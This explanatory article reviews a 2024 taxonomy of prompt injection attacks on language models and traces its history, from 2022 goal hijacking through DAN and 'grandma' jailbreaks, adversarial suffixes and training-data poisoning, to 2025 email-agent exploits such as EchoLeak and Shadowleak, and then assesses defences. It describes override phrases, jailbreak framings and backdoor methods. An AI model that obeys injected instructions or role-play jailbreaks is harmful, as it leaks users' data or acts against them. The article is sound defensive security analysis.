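# Rossi et al.'s Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks (2024)

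## Prompt injection in 2022 and 2023, and how the authors compiled their list

In *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024) asked which types of prompt injection attack exist and whether they fall into groups. A prompt injection is text that makes a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, follow an attacker's instructions. The researchers wanted to list the known attacks as fully as possible and to give developers and ordinary users a checklist of what to expect. Three of the four authors worked at Copenhagen Business School and the fourth at Temple University in Philadelphia. Copenhagen Business School announced the paper on 31 January 2024 as a new preprint, meaning a paper released before peer review.

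The scheme has ten classes, six for direct prompt injection and four for indirect. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the model's input. In indirect injection, the text reaches the model through, for example, an email, a web page or an unsuspecting user. The authors also counted jailbreaks as prompt injection, which not everyone in the field would do. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse.

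### Why a model can confuse data with instructions

A developer who builds an application on a language model usually starts by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions for the model's job. The software then combines this prompt with whatever the user types, and often with outside material such as a search result or an email, into a single input for the model. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) gave the example of a translation service that pastes the user's text below an instruction to translate it. The model translates an ordinary sentence, but if the user enters an order to disregard the instruction and print something else, the model may well follow that order instead.

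Nothing in how a language model works prevents this. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that a model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Developers can train it to give more weight to some passages than to others, but it still has no separate channel for commands. In the post's example, a recruiter's tool uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction even though the developer meant the whole document as material to be judged.

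The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack that works in a similar way. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it, and perhaps to delete a table. Willison called this the obvious parallel. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. Willison hoped that a language model could likewise accept instructions in one slot and data in another. A reader soon pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had two such slots, and that text in the data slot could still take over the model. Four days after proposing the name, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*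 that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought the two-slot solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time.

### The first reports and the first measurements, 2022

Rossi and colleagues note that claims differ about who discovered the attack. The earliest dated report they cite is in Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble, an AI safety company, wrote privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 that users could override the guardrails of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, with plain-language commands. OpenAI confirmed receipt half an hour later. Preamble called the attack "command injection" and kept it private until 22 September, after others had made it widely known.

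On 13 May 2022 a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built around GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, and used the words "prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credited that user with coining the term four months before he did. Rossi and colleagues do not mention the tweet in their history, which they wrote before this correction.

Public attention began with Riley Goodside, a data scientist who posted several examples on Twitter on 11 September 2022. In one, Goodside used the developer's part of the prompt to warn GPT-3 that the text to be translated might contain tricks and that it must not fall for them, but the trick still worked. The next day Goodside suggested wrapping the user's text in quotation marks as a data string, but someone soon found a way around that too. Later that week, as Willison recounts, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot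 that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Twitter users got it to recite its instructions and, in one case, to promise to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

These anecdotes could not show how often such attacks succeed. The first figures came in November from Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, a paper for a workshop on machine learning safety. They studied goal hijacking, in which the attacker wants the model to abandon its task and do something else, and prompt leaking, in which the attacker wants to read the system prompt. According to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), a hijack succeeded if the model printed a target phrase instead of doing its intended job, and a leak succeeded if it printed some or all of its instructions.

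Perez and Ribeiro took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and attacked them with a program called PromptInject. The program built each attack from interchangeable parts: an instruction to ignore the preceding text, a delimiter (characters separating the attack from that text), and the phrase the model was supposed to print. By changing one part at a time, they could see what each contributed.

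Their best-known result is a 58.6% success rate for goal hijacking, measured on the model text-davinci-002 with a ten-character delimiter and a hostile target phrase about hating humans. Without the delimiter, the rate was 43.6%. A harmless target phrase raised the rate from 58.6% to 70.0%, while a phrase about killing all humans lowered it to 49.3%. Prompt leaking was harder and depended even more on wording. A plain request to print the instructions worked 2.9% of the time. Asking the model to spell-check them raised the rate to 12.1%, and adding the word "instead" raised it to 23.6%.

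Perez and Ribeiro hijacked the four older GPT-3 models they tried far less often, between 13.8% and 30.5% of the time, and concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. This is plausible, since a model that is better at following instructions should be better at following an attacker's, but their results support it only weakly. Among the older models, the rate did not consistently rise with capability (text-curie-001 was hijacked less often than text-babbage-001, at 23.8% against 29.5%), and the big jump occurred at a single model. The experiment does show that handwritten attacks of a sentence or so, requiring no special knowledge, worked on a widely used commercial model about half the time.

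### Bing Chat and the discovery of indirect injection, 2023

Prompt leaking made the news in February 2023, when Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine. Kevin Liu, a computer science student at Stanford, told it to disregard its earlier instructions and describe the document above the conversation. It answered with its system prompt, which named the chatbot "Sydney" and included instructions to introduce itself as Bing and not to disclose the name Sydney. According to Willison (2023), who published part of the text, the prompt also included a rule to refuse anyone who asked to see the rules, because they were confidential. The model received that rule and Liu's request as text in the same input, and it followed the request.

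The technology site BGR reported that Microsoft had confirmed the rules as genuine. The Decoder, in *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*, had warned that the chatbot might have made them up, as language models can when asked for their instructions. Fortune (2023) quoted a Microsoft spokesperson who described Sydney as an old codename for a chat feature that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020.

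In all these cases the person attacking the model was also the person using it. The same month, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Not what you've signed up for* that once an application fetches web pages or reads email, anyone who can write a page or send a message can put instructions in front of the model, and the victim is an innocent user. They named this indirect prompt injection and described four ways of delivering it.

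Passive delivery means leaving the text where a model will find it. An attacker might plant it on a website and push the site up the search rankings, or put it into a public code repository that a code-completion tool reads. The Bing Chat sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page was open, and the team found that it would act on text invisible to the human reader. With active delivery, the attacker sends the text to the model, for instance in an email that an automated assistant will process. User-driven delivery means tricking people into entering the text themselves. One published exploit added an injection to text that visitors copied from a website, which some might then paste into ChatGPT. The fourth method, hidden delivery, makes an injection harder to detect. The attacker might use a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, put the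 text inside an image, encode it, or make it appear only when the model runs a program. Hidden delivery is a kind of disguise, so an attacker could combine it with any of the other three methods.

Greshake and colleagues tried out attacks on Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. They were especially worried about email assistants that can both read and send messages, because an injection could make the assistant forward the same injection to the user's contacts, as a computer worm does. Their qualitative demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible against real products in early 2023, but gave no success rate to compare with Perez and Ribeiro's. They classified the attacks by the harm done (data theft, fraud, malware and so on) because they expected techniques to change, whereas Rossi and colleagues later classified attacks by technique.

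### How the authors searched, selected and tested

Rossi and colleagues began collecting material in May 2023, when most information about prompt injection was in preprints, blog posts and forum threads. For the academic literature, they reviewed every English-language result that Google Scholar returned for "prompt injection" from May 2022 to September 2023. They found 123 papers that discussed it as an attack or a security threat, the vast majority of them preprints. They then excluded papers that mentioned it only in passing, but do not report how many remained.

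For the rest, they searched Google, arXiv, GitHub, Medium and Twitter for "prompt injection" and "jailbreak". They also read through two Reddit forums, ChatGPT and ChatGPTJailbreak, and jailbreakchat.com, a site that listed prompts known to work on ChatGPT and let visitors vote on them. They did the main search in May and June 2023 and a supplementary one in September.

An attack was listed if several sources documented it well enough, preferably with credible screenshots, or if the authors' own tests confirmed it. They tested on ChatGPT and GPT-3, and used GPT-4 as well for the one example they print in full. A well-documented attack could qualify even if it no longer worked, because developers were patching these weaknesses quickly and the authors wanted a record for the designers of future systems. This rule is sensible for deciding whether a type of attack has existed, but it doesn't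 help a developer who wants to know which attacks were still a threat when the paper appeared, since the authors did not record which ones had been patched. They also don't say which entries passed a test, how many attempts they made, or how often the model complied.

Rossi et al. did not test indirect attacks, on ethical grounds. A direct injection can be tried in private, where only the tester sees the output. They reasoned that testing a passive injection would have meant leaving malicious text on a web page for some time, and that testing a user-driven one would have meant deceiving people. The concern about deception seems right, but the one about web pages is less convincing, because Greshake and colleagues had already shown that researchers can build their own applications and attack those. Everything in the paper about indirect injection therefore depends on other people's reports.

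The search produced seventeen variants, thirteen direct and four indirect. (The introduction to the appendix gives the total as fifteen, but the table has seventeen entries.) The authors attribute the imbalance to direct attacks being easier to test and demonstrate. Their choice of sources must also have contributed, since jailbreakchat.com and the ChatGPTJailbreak forum collect prompts that people type into chatbots. The imbalance is therefore not evidence that direct attacks were more common in practice or more harmful.

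For each variant, the authors noted its usual name, its target, its objective and what the prompt looks like. They took the division into direct and indirect attacks from earlier work, chiefly that of Greshake and colleagues. They then classified direct attacks by how they get round a system's restrictions, and indirect attacks by how the text reaches the model. They do not describe having several people sort the attacks independently and compare results, though such a check might not have been very informative with so few variants. Seven of the ten classes, including all four indirect ones, have only one example each.

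The authors acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive and that they left out attacks they could not test or reliably verify, many of which had only one source. They also say that most of the attacks had been demonstrated on just one or two LLM interfaces (their term for the chatbots and programming interfaces through which people reach a model), usually OpenAI's. They therefore described the classes in general terms, assuming that an attack on ChatGPT would work elsewhere with "moderate to significant" changes. They did not test this assumption on any other company's model.

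## The ten classes of attack in the January 2024 paper

Rossi et al. distinguish the direct classes by how they get past restrictions and the indirect classes by attack route. The table lists all ten classes with the objectives and examples the paper gives. Many of the examples have nicknames from internet forums.

| Branch | Class | How it works | Objective | The paper's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
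| Direct | Double character | The prompt asks for two answers, one from a character that keeps the rules and one from a character that does not | Get past security measures and produce malicious output | Developer mode; DAN; ChatGPT chaos 2.0 |
| Direct | Virtualization | The prompt puts the model into an unrestricted mode or a made-up scenario | Same | Opposite mode; Alphabreak; Tom and Jerry; ChatGPT grandma; Copy Writer |
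| Direct | Obfuscation | The prompt disguises its forbidden content, for instance by encoding it | Same | Typos or synonyms in keywords |
| Direct | Payload splitting | The attacker supplies harmless-looking pieces and has the model combine them | Same | Instructions divided among several prompts |
| Direct | Adversarial suffix | The attacker adds a computed string of seemingly random words and characters to a harmful request | Same | Universal adversarial triggers |
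| Direct | Instruction manipulation | The prompt tells the model to reveal or ignore its system prompt | Reveal the setup, or change it to allow malicious output | Goal hijacking; prompt leaking |
| Indirect | Active injection | The attacker sends the injection to a system that will read it | Steal data, cause an unwanted output or make the model run a malicious prompt | An email with instructions for an AI assistant |
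| Indirect | Passive injection | The attacker leaves the injection in a public source | Cause misinformation or make the model run a malicious prompt | Hidden instructions on a website |
| Indirect | User-driven injection | The attacker persuades someone else to enter the injection | Trick that person into running a malicious prompt | A harmless-looking prompt that people copy from a forum |
| Indirect | Virtual prompt injection | The attacker tampers with training data so that the model acts as if its prompt held an extra instruction | Make the model behave as the attacker wishes | Negative answers about Joe Biden |

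### Double character and virtualization

A double-character prompt asks the model to answer twice, once as itself and once as a character without rules. The best-known of these characters is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The model may well refuse in the first answer, but the attacker only needs the second.

In virtualization, one answer is enough because the model produces the forbidden material as part of a fiction. The name comes from computing, where a virtual machine is a simulated computer running inside a real one. The only attack that Rossi and colleagues print in full is a virtualization attack they tried in June 2023. ChatGPT refused to explain how to hot-wire a car when asked directly. The user then asked it to play a late grandmother, a former criminal mastermind who used to recite the steps at bedtime. ChatGPT went through the steps in character, remarking that the tales were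 purely hypothetical. The prompt makes the request openly but places it in a fictional setting.

Fictional framing still worked as an attack in 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked RPO, a defence that adds a specially computed protective prompt to the model's input. They had a language model write attacks and learn from its failures, and it reached a success rate of 98%. The successful attack they print is framed as a request for help with a spy thriller, and a forum user could have written it in 2023.

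The double character and virtualization classes differ little. "Developer mode" is the first example of a double character in the paper's appendix, but the paper also mentions it when defining virtualization. Both placements make sense, since a developer-mode prompt can ask for one answer or two. But then the classes differ only in the number of answers, which is hardly a different method of getting past restrictions. The same overlap appears in *SafeScientist* (2025), a project on AI agents for scientific research. Its list of attacks gives "developer mode" as a keyword for double-character attacks and "developer simulation" as one for virtualization.

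### Obfuscation and payload splitting

Obfuscation and payload splitting both hide a request from a filter while leaving the model able to work it out. The paper's examples come from *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* by Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), who adapted them from tricks hackers use to get malicious programs past security software. For obfuscation, they misspelled the words a filter would look for or replaced them with synonyms. ChatGPT could correct the misspellings in its answer. For payload splitting, they cut a request into pieces, labeled each piece as a programmer would, and told the model to join the pieces and respond to the result.

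Rossi et al. tested the attacks on OpenAI's models, which had three defences at the time: a filter on prompts, a filter on outputs, and training to give useless answers to malicious requests. The test covered hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion, with five scenarios for each. An attack succeeded if it triggered none of the three defences. Obfuscation succeeded in all 25 scenarios, as did a virtualization attack that built up a fictional scene. Payload splitting succeeded in 92% of the scenarios that the defences had blocked when no attack was used.

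These percentages rest on very few cases. All ten scam and product prompts got through without an attack, as did three of the five phishing prompts. The filters blocked the plain prompt in only twelve scenarios, so 92% means eleven out of twelve. The researchers also allowed themselves up to nine attempts at writing each prompt. Still, the experiment shows that people without special expertise could get past the filters of early 2023. Kang and colleagues told OpenAI in January of that year, and its updates stopped many of the exact prompts but not modified versions.

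Rossi and colleagues define both classes a little differently from their source. Their definition of obfuscation mentions base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits, but Kang and colleagues tested only typos and synonyms and conjectured that encoding would work. In Rossi and colleagues' definition of payload splitting, the pieces arrive in several prompts, whereas the original experiment put them all in one. A filter that reads one message at a time could in principle catch the original attack, but in the version with several prompts no single message contains the whole request.

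An attack can also belong to both classes. In one of the 2023 examples, a request for a fraudulent disaster-relief email failed when the researchers only misspelled a keyword or only split the text, but succeeded when they did both.

Three years later, the same two ideas worked against a much stronger defence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers got past an earlier pair of filters at Anthropic, one for prompts and one for answers. Some testers scattered a harmful request through computer code and had the model reassemble it. Others told the model to disguise its answer, for example by giving dangerous chemicals innocent names, so that the answer looked harmless to a filter that checked it without the question.

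Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair of filters with one that reads each answer together with its prompt. Testers then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, less than half the rate with the old filters, which had 13 in 695,000. Disguising an attack also makes the model less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because the gap between the two figures suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

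### Adversarial suffixes

People write most direct injections by hand, but a program computes an adversarial suffix. The method comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They added 20 tokens to a harmful request and searched for the tokens that would make the model most likely to begin its answer by agreeing. If r is the request, s the suffix and t an agreeable opening that repeats the request, the program tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

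L(s) = −log p(t | r, s)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the opening. The researchers reasoned that once a model has started to comply, it will usually continue.

Trying every possible suffix would take far too long, so at each step the program uses the model's gradients to shortlist promising replacements for single tokens. The gradients estimate how much a small change in the input would alter L. The program tries a random batch from the shortlist, keeps the best one and repeats the process, for 500 steps in these experiments. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, so the team computed its suffixes on two openly available models, Vicuna and Guanaco, using 25 harmful requests at once. It then tried the suffixes on commercial models.

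Over 388 test requests, the attack succeeded 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2, 47.9% on Claude 1, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. A request counted as a success if any of the team's suffixes worked, so the attacker had several tries at each one. A single suffix computed on both open model families succeeded 47.4% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 29.1% on GPT-4. Without a suffix, no model complied with more than 8% of the requests. The team suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs and so resembled those models.

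Later evidence fits that suspicion. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), researchers computed suffixes on a small Qwen model and used them to attack agents, systems in which a language model calls tools and takes actions. On the original model, suffixes fitted to one task worked 61.3% of the time, and those fitted to many tasks worked 47.5% of the time. On larger Qwen models, the rate was between 22% and 36%. The suffixes largely failed on other model families, with a partial exception for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where they worked 7.7% of the time.

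Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and note that expert humans routinely do better. Computed suffixes are also easy to spot because they are gibberish. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) describes how a second kind of language model can guide the search towards readable text. A computed attack no longer has to look like a random set of words, so that part of the 2024 definition is out of date. The search methods are also improving. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised algorithms that beat more than 30 existing ones.

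*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many studies count an attack as successful whenever the answer contains no stock refusal phrase, which significantly overstates success rates. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, whether or not the answer was useful.

### Instruction manipulation

The sixth direct class contains prompts that make a model disclose or disregard its system prompt. Its two examples are goal hijacking and prompt leaking, the attacks that Perez and Ribeiro measured in 2022. Leaking can also help with a later attack, since an attacker who knows the instructions can write a prompt to get around them.

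The instruction manipulation class does not follow the sorting rule for direct attacks, because goal hijacking and prompt leaking are objectives. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* treats them as objectives. An attacker who encodes a request for the system prompt uses obfuscation to achieve instruction manipulation, so the attack fits both classes. Rossi and colleagues also describe goal hijacking more narrowly than their source does. They describe it as a way to obtain text that a chatbot usually filters, such as a racist statement, while Perez and Ribeiro also counted harmless phrases.

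The paper's simplest examples are commands to ignore what came before, but by 2025 attackers could succeed without one. Nasr and colleagues print one attack that presents the attacker's actions as a security check the agent must complete before it can do what the user asked. The defence repeated the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of its real task, which is of little use when the attack is presented as a step towards that task. The search method that produced the attack beat this defence more than 95% of the time.

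### Active, passive and user-driven injection

In a direct attack, the attacker usually wants the model's output, while in an indirect attack, the attacker may have no interest in the output and instead want the model to do something or send information somewhere. Rossi and colleagues illustrate active injection with a company whose language model reads and answers customer email. An attacker's email makes the model forward messages to the attacker's address. A harmless example of passive injection is white text on a white web page instructing any AI assistant that reads it to reply only in emojis. In user-driven injection, the attacker may lure the user with a false promise.

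These three classes follow the delivery methods of Greshake and colleagues, who also listed a fourth, hidden injection. Rossi and colleagues treat "hidden" as another name for user-driven. This looks like a misreading, since the earlier paper meant disguise, which does not need a user to paste anything. A later review of security in AI-assisted programming, *SOK* (2025), lists the four separately. Because the 2024 scheme merges hidden and user-driven injection, it has no class for disguise in an indirect attack. An encoded instruction in an email counts as an active injection, although the same text typed into a chatbot would count as obfuscation.

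Passive injection covers text on pages that a model reads while helping a user, as well as text on pages that developers may later scrape as training data for future models. The scraped text takes effect by changing the model itself, so this form of passive injection is close to the last class.

### Virtual prompt injection

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly through instruction tuning, or training it on requests paired with good answers. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, showed that an attacker could bias a model on a chosen topic by adding a few bad pairs. They collected questions on a topic, such as Joe Biden, and had another model answer them with an added instruction to be subtly negative. They then removed the instruction from the pairs. A model trained on these pairs behaves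 as if the missing instruction, the "virtual prompt", came with every question on that topic, but it behaves normally on other topics.

The appendix of the 2024 paper wrongly describes the poisoned data as containing the sentence "Describe Joe Biden negatively." Yan and colleagues deliberately left out any such sentence to make the tampering harder to notice. The definition in the main text does not contain this error.

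The experiments used Alpaca, a small assistant model with 52,000 training pairs. ChatGPT judged the sentiment of its answers to 200 test questions per topic. Replacing 52 training pairs, or 0.1%, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%, and replacing only 26 raised it to 26%. With 520 pairs replaced, negative answers about OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, but those about abortion rose only from 10% to 32%, perhaps because the model had already seen so much text about it. Poisoning worked better than putting the negative instruction directly in the prompt of an unpoisoned Alpaca, which produced only 11% negative answers about Biden.

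The team also tested two defences. Having ChatGPT grade the training pairs and discarding the poor ones removed most of the poison in most settings. Telling the finished model to avoid bias had almost no effect on the slanted opinions.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows, rather than rising with it as a figure like 0.1% suggests. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 100 documents were too few but 250 were enough, even though 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's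 training text.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later stage that includes instruction tuning. The researchers taught models to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The 2023 result is therefore probably better remembered as 52 examples than as 0.1%, though nobody has shown that slanted opinions follow exactly the same rule as these triggers.

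Souly and colleagues' 2025 study does not show that 250 web pages can take over a leading commercial model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones. The study also left open whether such poisoning survives the further training that turns a raw model into a product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that it can, in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with one of two designs for the poisoned data. However, the poison in that experiment made up 0.1% of the data, almost thirty times the share that 250 documents made up for the smallest model in the 2025 study.

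It is doubtful that virtual prompt injection is a form of prompt injection. Yan and colleagues contrast it with indirect prompt injection because nothing malicious enters the model's input during use, and they say it is strictly a targeted poisoning attack. Rossi and colleagues nevertheless made it their fourth indirect class. Yan and colleagues' view seems right, since a developer who inspected every prompt, email and web page reaching the model would find nothing malicious. The placement also splits training-data poisoning between two classes, since poisoned web pages that end up in training data count as passive injections, while poisoned instruction-tuning data counts as virtual prompt injection.

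### Uneven classes, slips and stated limits

Eight of the thirteen direct examples belong to the two role-play classes, double character and virtualization. Rossi et al. searched forums that were full of role-play prompts, so their scheme makes its finest distinctions among the attacks that hobbyists liked to share. The classes for computed suffixes and poisoned training data have very little in common with the others, and each has only one example.

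The paper has other slips besides the miscount in the appendix. The conclusion gives four direct and six indirect classes, but the paper's own tables list six direct and four indirect. The findings section describes all seventeen variants as "verified", although the authors tested none of the four indirect ones. For those, "verified" can only mean that other people had documented them.

Rossi and colleagues expected later researchers to add classes to their incomplete list and to drop some as defences improved. The suffix experiment supports their caution about attacks shown on only one or two systems, because the same set of strings succeeded with 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 but 2.1% on Claude 2.

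## The advice to developers and how it has fared, 2024 to 2026

Rossi and colleagues drew practical advice from their list, although they called their discussion of guidelines "very limited". They addressed companies that build an LLM interface, developers who build a service on someone else's interface, and end users.

Developers who build an interface have the most to do. They must deal with every direct class and also with user-driven injections, which depend partly on the interface's design. Rossi et al. doubted that anyone could make an interface fully safe, since even the leading AI companies were struggling to block attacks and computed attacks would probably improve. They raised the option of admitting only a small, vetted group of users, but cautioned that Meta's LLaMA model leaked to the public soon after researchers received it. The comparison is loose, because Meta had given out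 copies of the model, whereas a company that runs an interface keeps the model and can cut off a user.

Rossi et al. advised most developers of public applications to use an existing interface, such as the one for GPT-3. Commercial interfaces have weaknesses too, but many direct attacks do little damage to a service built on one. If someone gets a shop's chatbot to tell a racist joke, only that person sees it. Rossi et al. made an exception for services whose output passes automatically into another system, such as a database or a public web page. They also told developers to keep sensitive information out of the system prompt, which an attacker may be able to extract, and to set up "security measures" against indirect injection, but did not specify those measures.

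Rossi et al. saw indirect injection as the main threat to ordinary users. They advised users to treat a prompt copied from the internet like copied code, and to check that each instruction in it makes sense for the task. They also advised users to find out whether the developer of a browser plugin or email assistant is reliable before installing it.

### An assistant that reads and forwards email

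The paper's scenario for active injection, a customer-service email address managed by a language model, is a good test of this advice. Suppose a shop's AI assistant reads every incoming message, looks up orders, writes replies and forwards some messages to staff.

Active injection is the obvious threat, since anyone who knows the address can email the assistant instructions, for example to forward other customers' messages to an outsider. A sender can also use the techniques of the direct classes, such as asking for the system prompt (instruction manipulation), disguising the request to get it past a filter (obfuscation), or splitting it over two messages (payload splitting). A role-play prompt could produce an abusive reply sent from the shop's own address. Passive injection is also possible if the assistant opens web pages. User-driven injection could come through an employee who pastes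 in a prompt from a forum, and virtual prompt injection could come through unchecked training data if the shop tunes its own model.

To follow the advice, the shop would use an established company's model and remove any passwords or unpublished discount codes from the system prompt. It would also have to recognise that it falls under the exception, because forwarding an email is the kind of automatic output that makes an otherwise harmless attack dangerous. Rossi et al. do not say what such a developer should do. The shop could have an employee approve each forwarded message or remove the forwarding tool, but either change would leave staff with some of the work the assistant was meant to save them.

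### From exception to usual case

Most of the attacks that Rossi et al. collected in 2023 were aimed at chatbots that only produced text. Since then, it has become normal for AI agents to take actions automatically. In the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the model looks at web pages and clicks and types as the user would. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a successful injection could in principle forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files in the cloud.

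The clearest case of active injection is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. Aim Security found that an outsider could email a Copilot user's organisation account and that the assistant would later follow instructions in the email. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the assistant retrieved data from outside the email and encoded it into a request that the attacker could observe. The victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no attack on a customer.

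A similar flaw, Shadowleak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and send it to the attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the monitoring software on an employer's computers might not have recorded it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there is no evidence of victims.

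The advice to users would not have helped in either case. A victim who checked who made the product would have found Microsoft or OpenAI, and had no copied prompt to inspect. Rossi and colleagues' advice to developers about indirect injection was right but too general to have prevented these flaws.

Passive injection now appears on the open web. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. One per 100,000 is rare, but the average is a poor guide to the pages an agent is likely to visit, and an attacker can try to lead an agent to a particular page. Damianakis and Psounis also list an account takeover in an agentic browser among the working exploits that vendors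 have confirmed.

A demonstration against the Atlas browser in October 2025 falls between passive and user-driven injection. Fortune (2025) reported that a user had exploited Atlas by hiding "copy to clipboard" actions in buttons. The attacker plants such a button and waits, as in passive injection. But the attack takes effect only when someone pastes from the clipboard, much as in the 2023 exploit that tampered with text people copied from a website. The advice to read a copied prompt would help only if the victim checked the clipboard before pasting.

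OpenAI's advice to users of Atlas is more specific than the 2024 paper's. It recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites unless the task requires an account, and giving it a narrow task instead of telling it to review all email and do whatever is needed. It also advises users to read the confirmation requests that appear before a purchase or an outgoing email. Staying logged out seems the most dependable of these measures, because an agent cannot misuse an account it has no access to, whereas a confirmation request works only if the user reads it properly each time.

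### Safeguards inside the model

Rossi and colleagues based their division of labour on the claim that a "raw" LLM will produce whatever someone asks for, and that the restrictions are in the interface layer around it. This is a fair description of a model that has only learned to continue text, but it is wrong about the models most developers use, which have also been trained to refuse harmful requests. For example, Zou and colleagues, whose suffix attack is on the paper's own list, used open models with no company's filter around them, so the obstacle was the models' training to refuse.

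A service developer can add a filter or restrict a tool but usually cannot retrain another company's model. OpenAI can change both its model and the safeguards around it. To prepare Atlas, its researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would reason and act. The attacker can then revise the injection and try again several times before finalizing it. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the successful attacks and uses those attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

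In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. The automated attacker also found strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had described. This counts against another idea in the 2024 paper, that new tools could be tested with a standard set of known injections. Such a set could show whether old attacks still work, but a tool that passed might still fail against a new one.

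Building on an established interface is still good advice because the developer inherits this training, but it also makes the developer dependent on a particular model. The British government's guidance *AI Insights* (2026) warns that safeguards rarely transfer fully from one model version or vendor to another, and that models do not get the overnight patches people expect with other software. If the shop in the example switched to a newer model, it would have to test its assistant again.

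### Can there be a rule like the one for SQL?

Rossi et al. hoped that research would eventually produce design principles that prevent prompt injection in language models, just as existing principles let programmers connect to a database without risking SQL injection. By December 2025, two organisations with good reason to want such principles had publicly doubted that an equivalent fix would come.

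David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous because a language model, unlike a database, has no separation between commands and data for a programmer to enforce. Marking untrusted text, or training the model to give it less weight, can make attacks harder but cannot rule them out. Blocking known phrases is even less effective, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion later that month, comparing prompt injection to scams and saying it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

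David C prefers to compare prompt injection to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in David C's view a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers should assume that an attack may succeed and limit the damage it can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

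David C recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person has. In the shop example, a stranger who writes in may ask about their own order but may not read or forward other people's mail. The assistant should therefore be unable to read or forward that mail while it handles the stranger's message, and ordinary software, not the model, should enforce the limit. This rule gives the shop much more practical guidance than the 2024 advice did.

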